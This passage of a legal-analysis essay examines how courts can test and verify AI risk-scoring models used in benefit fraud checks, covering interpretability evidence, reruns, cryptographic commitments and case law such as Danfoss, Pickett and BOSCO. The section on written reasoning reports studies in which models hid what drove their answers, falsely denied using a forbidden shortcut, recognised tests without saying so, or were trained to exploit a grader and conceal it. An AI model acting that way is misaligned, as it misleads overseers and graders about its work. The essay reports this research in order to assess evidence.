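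Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects. They gave a model with 8 billion parameters pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measured how strongly it preferred "are" to "is". They used 300 pairs for each type of sentence to estimate which neurons mattered most, and 40 new pairs to test the result. In the test, they replaced every neuron outside the circuit with its average value and calculated

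faithfulness = (preference with the circuit alone − preference with every neuron averaged) / (preference of the full model − preference with every neuron averaged).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full model prefers the right verb by 5 points, the circuit alone by 4.8, and a model with every neuron set to its average value by 0. The faithfulness is then 4.8/5, or 0.96. They also ran the reverse test, setting the neurons in the circuit to their average values and leaving the rest alone. If the circuit is complete, the preference disappears. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests.

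A circuit that led from a claimant's name to an inferred origin and then to a higher score could help a court see whether an explanation describes the procedure "actually applied", as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires. Arora and colleagues found a circuit with a similar shape for questions that go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Changing the neurons for the state changed the answer. Assessing a family's file is much more complicated, however, and a circuit that explains 40 test sentences well on average might not explain what happened in one claimant's case.

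For years most researchers considered individual neurons a poor place to look for concepts, because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. They instead trained a second network to re-express the model's activations as a combination of "features", each of which would ideally stand for one concept. Features are often easier to name than neurons, but they only approximate the model's activity and leave some of it unexplained. If the agency's expert searched the features and found none for ethnicity, the model could still represent ethnicity in the unexplained activity.

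Several researchers argued in late 2026 that neurons are much easier to understand than the field had thought. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These estimates come from preliminary audits of one open model. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata warns that the new figure depends on what counts as one job and on how much weak activity the researcher includes.

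Shone and Dunlap support the optimistic view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). They looked at both what activates each neuron and what it contributes to the output, and checked their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' output to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Facts were usually spread across many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. One neuron promoted the word "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automated description of that neuron, based on what activates it, did not mention John. An expert who relied on such descriptions could easily overlook a neuron that contributes the concept of an ethnic group.

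Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurements of how accurate neuron descriptions are in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay. They had AI agents describe each neuron they studied in one open model, then had another model predict from the description whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The predictions were right 95% of the time, but the comparison was with random text, which is presumably easy. Distinguishing a passage about Moroccan claimants from one about Algerian claimants would be harder, and closer to what a court needs. They also switched neurons off and replaced their activity with activity simulated from the descriptions. This repaired 73% of the damage that the method could at best have repaired, so the descriptions missed a good deal of what the neurons did.

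Even if every neuron has a clear function, there may be too many neurons for anyone to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token (a word or part of a word) in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. For a file of 10,000 tokens, the largest model would need nearly three billion neuron activations.

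The two sides are partly answering different questions. A narrow question may involve only a few hundred neurons, which an expert could test thoroughly. A complete account of why the model gave a family a score of 62 would involve vastly more neurons, and would help a judge no more than the model's billions of weights would.

### Translating activations into words

A judge would find a written description of a model's internal activations much easier to use than a circuit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained two copies of a language model to produce such descriptions. The first copy receives the activations from one point in a text and describes them in words. The second estimates the activations from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the estimates match the original activations, and the estimates capture 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

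One of their cases is close to the ethnicity question. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in another language to messages written entirely in English. In one conversation it replied in Russian, and the descriptions indicated well before the reply that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The message mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They later found faulty training data, in which someone had translated the messages into English but left the replies in the original language. The descriptions gave the researchers the idea, but it is convincing because of the changed input and the training data.

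A court should be very reluctant to accept the descriptions without other evidence. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a sceptical test of the method, found that Anthropic's best translator was correct about 64% of the time on the general theme of a text, 28% on particular people and things, and 24% on details. Claims that recur at several points in the text are more reliable. But all these figures concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Nobody has an error rate for claims about what the model concluded, such as that a claimant was Moroccan.

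The same test also shows that a description can be false even when the second copy can rebuild the activations from it. The experimenters began by teaching a small model's translator to write false descriptions. After training, it captured 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for a normal translator, although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. The plausible share of the normal translator's claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. Anthropic's translator for a much larger model was considerably more accurate, so the exact figures may not apply to larger models.

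*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a different kind of translator, which answers questions about the activations. This would suit a court better, because the expert could ask whether the model represented the claimant as foreign. But the wording of a question can influence the answer, as a leading question can with a witness. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained translators of this kind, simple rewording shifted their scores by about 10% in either direction, and the translators sometimes gave confident but made-up answers.

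A translator's description may also draw on its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) used a controlled task to test whether translators reveal information available only from the model's internals, and found that their descriptions often reflected their own knowledge instead. If the translator has learned that a name is common in Morocco, its description may mention Morocco even though the agency's model never made the connection. The expert can use such a description to decide what to test next, but should not present it as the model's reason for selecting the claimant.

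### The model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A benefits agency could send this text to the family as an individual explanation, since it looks like a statement of reasons and costs almost nothing to produce. The explanation would be true only if the text reflects the computation that produced the score.

Anthropic's researchers have found clear cases where a model's written output does not reveal what influenced its behavior. In one experiment, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The result was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the service. In another case, a different Claude model used a programming shortcut that its instructions had forbidden, then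 added a line to its code stating that it had not used one. Descriptions of its activations referred to misleading whoever graded the work, but its written output did not.

The same researchers measured how often Claude's activations indicated that it was in a test when its writing did not. They translated the activations at 50 random points in each response, and counted the response if any translation referred to a test. They counted more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 sets of test tasks, and on seven of those ten, none of the written responses mentioned a test. The rate in ordinary coding conversations was 4%. The measurement depends on an imperfect translator, and on one task the written reasoning revealed more than the translations did. But it is good evidence that written reasoning can omit something the model represents internally.

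The problem may be getting worse. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An agency therefore shouldn't rely on a reassuring study of an older model.

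The agency can use its own files to measure how often the model's written reasoning omits a factor that affected the result. In the name test, changing the name altered the result for 30 households. An expert could read the model's reasoning for those 30 and count how often it mentioned the name or the claimant's origin. If it did so in only three cases, the reasoning omitted a factor that affected the result in the other 27. The agency could then hardly tell a court that such reasoning explains its decisions.

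Written reasoning is still worth disclosing because it can give the claimant strong grounds to demand further tests, for example if it includes a statement that a family's foreign name makes the claim suspicious. Reasoning that mentions only late declarations gives the agency very little support, because the name may have influenced the score anyway.

### How far a court can rely on these methods

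The judgments on SyRI, passenger data, facial recognition and credit scoring do not rest on evidence from inside a neural network, so they give a judge little help in weighing it. Developers have more experience with such evidence. Lindsey describes a growing need for forensic investigations after AI systems have behaved badly, including by attacking real computer systems or trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often need to establish what drove the model's decision, and a court reviewing a benefits check would ask much the same question.

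Optimists can also cite an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues in which AI agents investigated a model that its developers had deliberately trained to exploit an automated grader's biases and to hide that it was doing so. Using translated activations, some agents identified the cause without seeing the training data, which a claimant's expert will often lack too. Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes systems that would let specialists in a field question and correct a model without understanding its internals. A benefits lawyer could then do some of this work directly. But this is a research agenda, and Barez accepts that current methods rarely let people act on what they learn about a model.

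Sceptics can point out that the leading laboratories have lowered their own ambitions. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of how neural networks work, but Lindsey explains that it now prioritises research likely to help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. The team has found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely. Translating its internals into text is proving easier, and Anthropic uses monitors based on this method in production. Even so, the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had similarly turned away from complete explanation a year earlier.

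The sceptics are right to doubt anyone who claims to have read a model's reasons from its activations. Their case is weaker against an expert who asks a narrow question, changes one signal in hundreds of real files, reports the effects of random changes, and confirms the result by changing the inputs. Such evidence could be decisive when a clue is hard to remove from the text, or when the model behaves differently in tests. A monitor's standard of reliability also differs from a court's, because a company that watches millions of conversations needs a tool that rarely misses anything, whereas an expert with one file can spend a week checking a single result.

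The tools for reading a model's internals change quickly. Anthropic's researchers published the J-lens, a method for reading out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, soon released an improved version because noisy data had corrupted some of the readings. A newer tool might give a different reading by the time of the hearing, even if the agency's model has not changed since the expert's report. The expert should record the versions of both the tool and the model, and repeat the analysis if a better version of the tool has come out.

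## Checking that the disclosed evidence is true

An expert who tests a language model can learn nothing about the claimant's case if the agency handed over a different version from the one that scored him. Most evidence about a model comes from its owner, who may be mistaken or have reasons to mislead. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Vienna judges saw clear signs that the company had given CK false information. A court therefore needs to compare the owner's account with what the system does, and how thoroughly it can do so depends on its expert's access to the system.

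### Levels of access

| Access | What an expert can check | What the expert still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Whether the agency's account is consistent and covers the right version | Whether the software does what the documents describe |
| Queries (submitting files and seeing the scores) | How the score changes when one fact changes, and how often the model is right about cases with known answers | Whether the same version scored the claimant |
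| Code and weights | Every step of the calculation, including programming mistakes | Whether the agency ran this code on the day, and whether high-scoring households were overpaid |
| Training data | Wrong labels, missing groups and outdated benefit rules | What the finished model learned from the data |
| Live logs | Which facts, version and score belong to each decision, and what staff did next | Whether the recorded facts were true |

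The right combination of access depends on the model. A scorecard has no training data if an official chose the points, and its code may fit on a page. An expert can learn very little from a neural network's code without the weights. For most proportionality questions, queries and logs together are more useful than code, because the expert can test alternatives with queries and see in the logs what happened to real families. But an owner who can recognise an auditor's queries can make the system behave better on them than it does in ordinary use.

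### Reading the code or testing the program

*State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), decided by the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey, concerned a murder charge. Police arrested Mr Pickett after two men fired into a crowd, killing one person and wounding another. Some of the DNA on the guns and a ski mask was unsuitable for ordinary analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to a private company. Its program, TrueAllele, calculates how much better the DNA evidence fits a particular person than an unrelated one. The program linked Mr Pickett to a revolver and the mask.

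His lawyers asked for the source code and the records of how the company had developed and tested it. The company said the code was a trade secret, but offered to let a defence expert read it under video surveillance if the expert took notes only by hand and accepted an automatic fine of $1 million for any breach. The program has about 170,000 lines. The company's co-founder, who was also the State's expert witness, estimated that someone reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to read it all.

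The State argued that the defence did not need the code because more than 30 validation studies supported the program. Outside groups and experts filed briefs identifying serious weaknesses in those studies. Two computer scientists wrote that people from the company or law enforcement had taken part in 35 of the 36 studies. According to another brief, the version used on Mr Pickett's samples was newer than every study the State cited.

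The appeal judges ordered access to the code, bug reports, change logs and test records under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. They required a defendant to show a particular need for access first, and held that Mr Pickett had done so. They based the ruling on the right to a fair trial and on a rule that the science behind expert evidence must be generally accepted in its field, and did not apply proportionality.

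The judges also relied on two similar DNA programs in which, they said, code review had exposed serious faults. The State asked them to reconsider. According to Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, the State argued that testing, not code review, had found those faults. STRmix (2021), the maker of one of the other programs, objected that some of the briefs described its software incorrectly.

This dispute matters because a court can grant query access much more easily than access to code. Testing finds errors that affect the cases somebody thought to test, but a person reading the code may notice an instruction that affects only rare cases, such as households with more than ten rent changes, and can then ask the tester to create such a case. The judges also had a less disputed example from an earlier New Jersey case, in which outside reviewers found significant errors in a breathalyser's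 code.

A benefits agency needs code review less than a DNA laboratory does, at least when it defends a whole scheme. Its caseworkers find out whether the households they check were overpaid, so the measured precision already includes the effect of any programming mistakes, whereas a laboratory seldom learns for certain whose DNA was on a gun. But when a family challenges its own score, the average precision is weak evidence that the score was calculated correctly, and an error in the code could decide the case.

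Under the EU's AI Act, regulators investigating a high-risk system can demand its source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other tests and audits or found them insufficient. A court could sensibly also require testing before disclosure of source code, unless the claimant has already found an unexplained result.

### An independent rerun

In a rerun, someone outside the agency puts the same facts through the same model and checks whether the same score comes out. For example, if the agency says that the lone mother scored 62 in March, they check whether the model gives 62 again.

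The expert first identifies which version of the model was in use on the day of the decision, which the change log should show. The expert then needs a copy of that version, and of the code that prepares its data, on a computer that the agency does not control. The code matters because an error in preparing the data, such as miscounting a family's rent changes, can alter the score as much as a wrong weight. If the agency rents its model over the internet, it needs a contract that obliges the supplier to keep old versions available.

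Next, the expert draws a random sample from the complete list of scored households. The agency should not choose the sample, since it could pick cases it knows will reproduce. The expert can check that the list is complete by comparing it with the benefit payments for that month.

The expert then runs the mother's recorded facts through the model. If the result is 48 instead of 62, the agency has supplied the wrong version of the model, lost some of the data or described the process incorrectly, and it has to explain which. The expert does the same for the sample, checking each result against the logged score and the agency's decision to select the household or not. For perhaps 50 files, the expert should also compare the recorded facts with the original forms, because if a declaration date was recorded wrongly, the rerun will reproduce the same wrong score.

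The parties should agree beforehand on what counts as a mismatch. A scorecard should give exactly the same total every time. A neural network's scores can differ in the last few decimal places on different hardware, so the expert might accept two scores as matching if they are within 0.1 of each other and on the same side of the cut-off. A language model may score the same file 58 on one run and 51 on another, so the expert can check only whether the logged score falls within the range of repeated runs. If that range includes the cut-off, the judge should know that the agency selected the family partly by chance.

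The report should list every mismatch, including those the agency can explain, so that the judge can decide whether the explanations are convincing.

The size of the sample determines how much a clean result proves. If a share *q* of all decisions would fail to reproduce, the chance that *n* randomly drawn decisions all reproduce is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For 300 decisions and a mismatch rate of 1%, that is

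0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

If all 300 sampled decisions reproduce, the court can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1%. When no decision fails, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 decisions. If one of the 300 fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

One percent of 100,000 households is 1,000, and a deliberate exception could affect far fewer. Suppose an official raised the scores of 40 families by hand so that caseworkers would visit them. A sample of 300 from all the scored households would have an 11% chance of including any of the 40, while a sample of 300 from the 5,000 households selected for visits would have a 92% chance. The expert should therefore sample the selected households separately.

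Reproducing a decision exactly in a rerun does not show that the model works well. A rerun of MiDAS, Michigan's fraud-detection system, would probably have reproduced nearly all its false accusations, because the system applied its averaging rule consistently.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A rerun requires the agency to give somebody the model. If the agency prepares in advance, cryptography can replace part of that check without anyone outside the agency seeing the model.

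Checking the evidence can begin with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight in the model file produces a completely different string, and if the hash function is sound, nobody can in practice create a second file with the same string. The agency sends the string to a regulator on the day a version of the model enters service. This commits the agency to that version, because if it later substitutes another model, the strings will not match.

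A short scorecard needs extra protection. If each of its four items is worth between 0 and 30 points and the cut-off is between 0 and 100, there are only about 93 million possible scorecards. A laptop could hash them all in minutes and find the one whose hash matches. The agency should therefore add a long random number to the file before hashing it, and reveal that number only to people allowed to check the file.

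A zero-knowledge proof lets the agency prove a statement about the committed file while keeping the file secret. In the mother's case, the statement would be that the model with this string, applied to these facts, gives 62. Software breaks the calculation into additions and multiplications and combines them into an equation between polynomials, which holds at every point only if every step is correct. The court's software checks the equation at one random point. Two different polynomials of degree one million or less can agree at no more than a million points, so if the point is drawn from, say, 10⁷⁰ numbers, a false calculation has practically no chance of passing. The agency also masks its numbers with random values so the check doesn't reveal the weights.

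Producing such a proof takes far more computation than running the model. This isn't a problem for a scorecard but can be a serious one for a large language model. An agency with enough computing power could attach a proof to each of its 5,000 selections, which would show that it had used the same model for everyone.

The proof doesn't show that the model was justified. A scorecard that gave five points for being born in a particular month could still have a valid proof for every household. The proof also doesn't check the input data, so a wrong declaration date would go undetected unless another body, such as the tax office, has certified the data. And if the agency makes its first commitment only after the family sues, the proof can't establish which model it used in March. Proofs are most useful where the agency has a good reason for secrecy and the court has other evidence of how well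 the model works.

### Justifying secrecy

Withholding evidence about a model can itself limit a person's rights. *Restricting access to AI decision-making in the public interest* (Warthon, 2024) explains that EU governments may restrict access to information about automated decisions to prevent manipulation or to avoid overloading officials. But the GDPR and the EU Charter require the restriction to be necessary and proportionate, so the court can ask the same four questions about the restriction as about the model.

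Suppose the agency refuses to tell families that a late declaration earns 20 points, because they might game the system. Preventing gaming is a legitimate aim, but keeping this rule secret does little to serve it, since a family that knew the rule would send its declaration on time. The argument for secrecy was stronger for SyRI's lock-up garages, so the agency should justify secrecy for each item separately.

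Spain's Supreme Court examined two other common reasons for secrecy, intellectual property and security, in a case about BOSCO. Electricity companies use this government program to check whether customers qualify for a discount meant for vulnerable households. The company enters the customer's details and sees a green or red flag, but no reasons for a refusal. In September 2018, a transparency foundation asked the ministry for the program's technical specification, test results and source code. The foundation later told the courts that the program had wrongly refused widows and had required a consent from large families that the rules did not require.

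Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to hand over everything except the code, and two courts upheld that exception. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 1119/2025, de 11 de septiembre de 2025* (2025) overturned both courts' decisions and gave the foundation a right to the code, seven years after the request.

The judges accepted that the State held the copyright in BOSCO. But copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment, and that purpose is much weaker when the State writes a program for its own public functions. The national cryptology centre had advised that revealing source code makes the vulnerabilities of any application more severe. The judges replied that treating a risk common to all software as sufficient reason to refuse access would block access to every public program. They also thought outside readers might find weaknesses early enough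 for the State to fix them. The State could reduce the remaining risk of unauthorised use by requiring confidentiality or banning other uses of the code.

They also held that the ministry's explanation of how BOSCO worked was not enough, because nobody could use it to check in detail whether the program followed the law. That reasoning applies less directly to risk models. BOSCO is supposed to carry out rules written by the legislature and ministers, so a reader can compare the code with those rules. But no regulation sets how many points a late declaration should earn, so the court needs data on outcomes to judge whether 20 is right.

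The court applied Spain's access-to-information law and tested whether the secrecy was proportionate, but not whether BOSCO was. Civio's own account, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, treats the ruling as a key precedent for automated systems in public administration. This seems fair for software that the State wrote. A private supplier has a stronger claim to protect its investment, and the judges' reasoning on copyright would help much less against that claim.

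When secrecy is partly justified, the court can choose who sees the material. A confidentiality order, like the one in *Pickett*, gives the claimant's expert access, and is usually the best option because that expert has a reason to look for mistakes. A court-appointed expert, like the one in Vienna, is the next best. Disclosure to the court alone protects the secret most, but the claimant cannot challenge the evidence and the judge may have no technical training, so it suits a short list of fraud indicators much better than a neural network.

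### Loomis and the Houston teachers

Two American courts reached very different conclusions about scores produced by secret formulas. Eric Loomis was awaiting sentence in Wisconsin when COMPAS, a commercial tool, rated him a high risk for reoffending. He sought a new sentencing hearing, arguing that he could not challenge the tool's scientific validity while its formula was secret. The developer refused to disclose the formula, claiming it was a trade secret. He had also said he did not design COMPAS for sentencing, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes.

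In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against Mr Loomis, holding unanimously that using the score did not violate due process if the sentencing court observed certain limits. The judges reasoned that he had been able to check the questions and answers on his report. According to Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, officials must now warn judges that the tool is proprietary, that nobody has validated it in Wisconsin, and that researchers have questioned whether it disproportionately rates Black offenders as high risk. Judges also cannot use the score to justify a longer or shorter sentence.

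Checking the answers is useful, as the lone mother's declaration shows, but it would not reveal a mistake in the formula. The warnings are also hard to act on, because a judge who reads that a score may be unreliable does not know whether it is too high or too low for the defendant.

The Houston school district rated teachers with a statistical model that estimated their effect on pupils' test results, and planned to dismiss those with low ratings. The supplier treated its software as a trade secret, and even the district could not verify the scores. The district told teachers that it would not recalculate one person's score after a data error, because that would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's results. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the teachers asked a federal court to stop the district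 from using the scores to dismiss people.

The judge rejected the teachers' claim that the policy was irrational, under a test about as lenient as the suitability step, but allowed their procedural due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The judge did not think the supplier had to reveal its secrets. If secret scores are incompatible with due process, the district has to stop relying on them, and the supplier can keep its software secret. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

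Both courts applied due process, so neither decided whether a less intrusive method would have served the aim. The Houston approach is still the better guide for proportionality review, because the state has to justify its measure and cannot do so with a score it is unable to check itself.

### A right to test instead of a right to an explanation

The Houston teachers had to sue before anyone considered whether they could verify their scores. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes "evidentiary rights" that would apply much earlier. Anyone who receives an adverse decision could ask within 30 days to test the system that produced it. They could submit up to 50 altered versions of their own file and see the resulting scores, without seeing the code or weights.

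The organisation would have to use the version of the model that made the decision, keep its logs for three years, and bear the consequences if evidence was missing. If a change that ought to be irrelevant moved the person across the cut-off, or moved their ranking by more than 15 percentile points, the organisation would have to justify the difference. In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42 against a pass mark of 0.60, and her score rises to 0.71 when she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011. For fraud detection, a licensed representative would do the testing, to make the system harder to game.

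Under this proposal, the lone mother's representative could add a partner to her file and see her score fall to 52, regardless of which counterfactual the agency chose to give her.

Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025. Claimants with at least partial access to evidence won 101 of the 109 cases that had ended. Those without access won one of 11. A detailed explanation made no visible difference, and all four claimants who had an explanation but no access to evidence lost.

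These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Stewart accepts that they probably reflect which cases people bring and pursue, and does not claim that access caused the wins. In borderline cases, Stewart also recorded partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general. Claimants with specific claims are likely to have better cases regardless of access. A single researcher did all the coding, and 48 of the 168 cases were ongoing.

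The proposal doesn't depend on the statistics, and a few dozen extra queries take few resources to run. But it protects the model's internals only if the model is complicated. Four queries to the mother's scorecard, each removing one item, would reveal the points for all four items. The agency may have no good reason to hide those points, but if it does, a limit of 50 queries won't keep them hidden. A court reviewing proportionality would still need the agency's outcome data.

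### Records the law already requires

EU law already requires some of the necessary records. Since May 2018, the GDPR has required organisations to record what personal data they process and why, and to be able to show that they comply with the law. They must also assess the impact of high-risk processing before it starts. These rules do not require a benefits agency to log each household's score or the version of the model that produced it.

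Police forces fall under a separate directive, which requires logs showing when someone consulted or disclosed personal data and, as far as possible, who did so. Older police systems could be given extra time to comply, but only until 6 May 2026. These logs would help show that an officer looked up a match, but they may not show which version of the software produced it.

The AI Act requires more for high-risk systems. The provider must document the design, training data and tests, and keep that documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. The system must log events automatically, and both the provider and the organisation using it must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A public body must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using such a system. The AI Omnibus postponed these duties to December 2027, or as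 late as August 2030 for public authorities with older systems.

Six months is much too short a time to keep logs for litigation. If the agency selects a family in March and the family finds a lawyer in October, the agency may already have lawfully deleted the log. The case against CNAF was still in its written phase more than a year after it began.

Data protection law forbids an agency to keep personal data longer than necessary, but answering a possible legal challenge is a good reason to keep a limited record until the deadline for bringing one has passed. For the four-item scorecard, the facts, score and version number for all 100,000 households would take up about as much storage space as a few photographs.

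## What a court can do when the evidence falls short

If the benefits agency has already deleted the lone mother's log, a court order cannot recover it. The judge must still decide her case, and therefore which side the missing evidence should count against. That depends largely on whether the agency is withholding a record, has destroyed it, or never ran the test that would have produced it.

The responses below run roughly from the mildest to the most severe.

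| Response | In the mother's case | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Order more disclosure | The agency hands over its scoring rule and her log | The evidence exists, so nobody has to guess |
| Appoint an expert | Someone independent reruns her score | The parties' experts disagree, or she cannot afford one |
| Draw an adverse inference | The judge assumes that the deleted log would have helped her | The agency gains nothing by destroying records |
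| Shift the burden of proof | The agency must prove that it did not discriminate against lone parents | Only the agency has the information |
| Accept a compensating safeguard | The rule stays secret, but an independent body has tested it | The agency has a good reason for secrecy |
| Suspend use | The agency selects households at random until it has tested the model | Further harm would be hard to undo |
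| Annul the decision | The agency has to decide her case again | The fault may not affect other decisions |
| Disapply the law | The agency can no longer score anyone under it | The law itself lacks the necessary limits |

A court can draw an adverse inference to settle a particular fact, or shift the burden of proof, which determines who loses if a fact stays uncertain. The state normally has to justify an interference, so shifting the burden matters most for what the claimant would otherwise have to prove, such as discrimination. This is why CNAF and its opponents are arguing about the burden of proof.

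If a court suspended the scores and the agency went back to random checks, the number of correctly paid lone parents it checked each year would fall from 1,700 to about 975. But the number of other correctly paid households it checked would rise from 2,400 to 3,875, and it would find 750 fewer overpayments. A judge might do better to let the agency keep using the scores, but forbid it to stop anyone's payments until a caseworker has confirmed the overpayment.

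Some judges cannot order a suspension. The Dutch Council of State's 2021 report *Digitalisering wetgeving en bestuursrechtspraak* explains that an administrative judge in the Netherlands can annul a decision and order a new one by a deadline, with a penalty for delay. The judge cannot ban the algorithm behind the decision, because Dutch law treats the use of an algorithm as a factual act, not as a decision that people can appeal. The mother could therefore win her case and be scored by the same model a month later. To stop the model, she would have to go to a civil court, as the SyRI claimants did.

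### The opaque pay system in *Danfoss*

The EU's Court of Justice gave the classic argument for shifting the burden of proof in *Handels- og Kontorfunktionærernes Forbund i Danmark / Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening, en nombre de Danfoss* (1989), usually called *Danfoss*. Danfoss paid everyone in a pay grade the same basic wage and added individual supplements, mainly for flexibility, training and seniority. Employees knew their total wage, but not which criteria the company had applied to them or how much each criterion had added to their pay. Their union first brought a claim on behalf of two women and lost because it had compared too few people. It then presented figures for 157 workers, which showed that men earned 6.85% more on average.

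The Court held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and women show that they earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that it does not discriminate. Women in this position could compare only averages, so without this shift in the burden of proof they would have no effective way to enforce equal pay in court (paragraph 13). To meet that burden, the employer would have to show how it had applied its criteria, which would make the system transparent (paragraph 15).

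Much of this reasoning also applies to a risk model. The mother knows that the agency selected her but not why, just as the women at Danfoss knew their pay but not its components. If the agency selects 10% of lone parents and under 4% of other households, and gives no explanation, a court can reasonably require it to account for the difference. The agency also has far more cases than the 157 in Danfoss.

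In *Danfoss*, the union had pay figures for both sexes, but the mother knows only her own result. She cannot rely on *Danfoss* until she has selection rates by family type, so a court may first have to order the agency to produce them. CNAF's opponents could cite such rates only because they had obtained an internal study.

The comparison is also harder to interpret than in Danfoss. The workers there were doing the same work or work of equal value, whereas lone parents and couples may differ in how often the agency overpays them. The Court reasoned that if "flexibility" meant the quality of someone's work, and women systematically did worse on it, the employer must have misapplied it, because the Court found it inconceivable that women's work was generally worse (20). A judge cannot similarly assume that overpayment rates are equal. The agency should be free to rebut the claim with results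 from random checks, and shifting the burden of proof gives it a strong reason to carry them out.

*Danfoss* required the employer to justify some pay criteria in more detail than others. The employer had to show that extra training mattered for the worker's specific tasks (23), but it could reward seniority without special justification, since experience generally helps people do their jobs (24). The Court of Justice returned to seniority pay in *Cadman* (2006). According to the summary in Jurisprudence of the European Union's *Equal pay for men and women*, the burden does not shift for a seniority system unless the worker can substantiate likely discrimination. A court could similarly accept a published rule about late declarations more readily than 856 unexplained inputs.

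The right outcome is less clear if the agency publishes a neural network that nobody can follow. Even with the network public, the mother can't trace her result to its causes, and that inability was the basis of *Danfoss*. I expect the agency would have a better answer if it also let her representative test altered versions of her file, because its system would then not be totally opaque.

### What the Dutch and Italian courts required

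Dutch judges have mostly dealt with opaque automated decisions by demanding better disclosure. Their leading case concerned AERIUS, software that calculates how much nitrogen a farm or road will deposit on protected nature sites. Under a national programme, the result helped determine whether a farm needed a permit to expand and whether the authorities could grant one.

In May 2017, the Dutch Council of State held that software used in permit decisions could be a "black box" for people challenging them. Benhadi (2019) explains in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht* that the ministers therefore had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the software fully, in time and on their own initiative. Others had to be able to assess these and dispute them with reasons, and the court had to be able to review the permits.

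The ministers had published 190 factsheets, but Benhadi lists ten gaps that the judges found. For example, the government had assumed that a certain percentage of farms would close, without showing where the percentage came from. It had also exempted projects with very small deposits from the permit requirement, but the calculations behind the exemption were missing. The judges told the ministers to repair the gaps.

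An earlier case shows why the judges insisted that the government disclose information on its own initiative. In 2015, a minister admitted that an expert could not check or reproduce the noise study for a road in Groningen from the documents supplied, but argued that the objectors could have made an appointment to inspect the data. The Council of State rejected this argument because nobody had told the objectors they could do so.

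The judges narrowed the duty in 2018, in a case about another road. According to Raad van State, an authority must volunteer the inputs specific to the decision, such as the speed limit on the planned road. It does not have to volunteer standard data used for every decision, but it must supply them if a challenger needs them and, where possible, specifies which ones. By analogy, the benefits agency would send the mother her recorded facts automatically, but she would have to request the data behind the weights.

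In August 2018, the Dutch Supreme Court applied the AERIUS reasoning to automated property valuation, holding that homeowners must be able to check the choices, data and assumptions behind a model's valuation of their home. In another 2018 ruling, the court held that the documents an authority must send to the judge can include electronic files. Without that rule, an authority could accept the duty to be transparent and still withhold the relevant spreadsheet.

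Italy's Council of State reviewed an algorithm that the education ministry had used to assign teachers to posts around the country, sending some of them far from home. In decision 2270 of April 2019, the court accepted that the ministry could use an algorithm, but held that it must be knowable. People had to be able to learn who had created it, how they had developed it, how it reached decisions, including what it prioritized, and which data it treated as relevant. The court found the procedure defective because nobody could understand how the ministry had assigned the posts.

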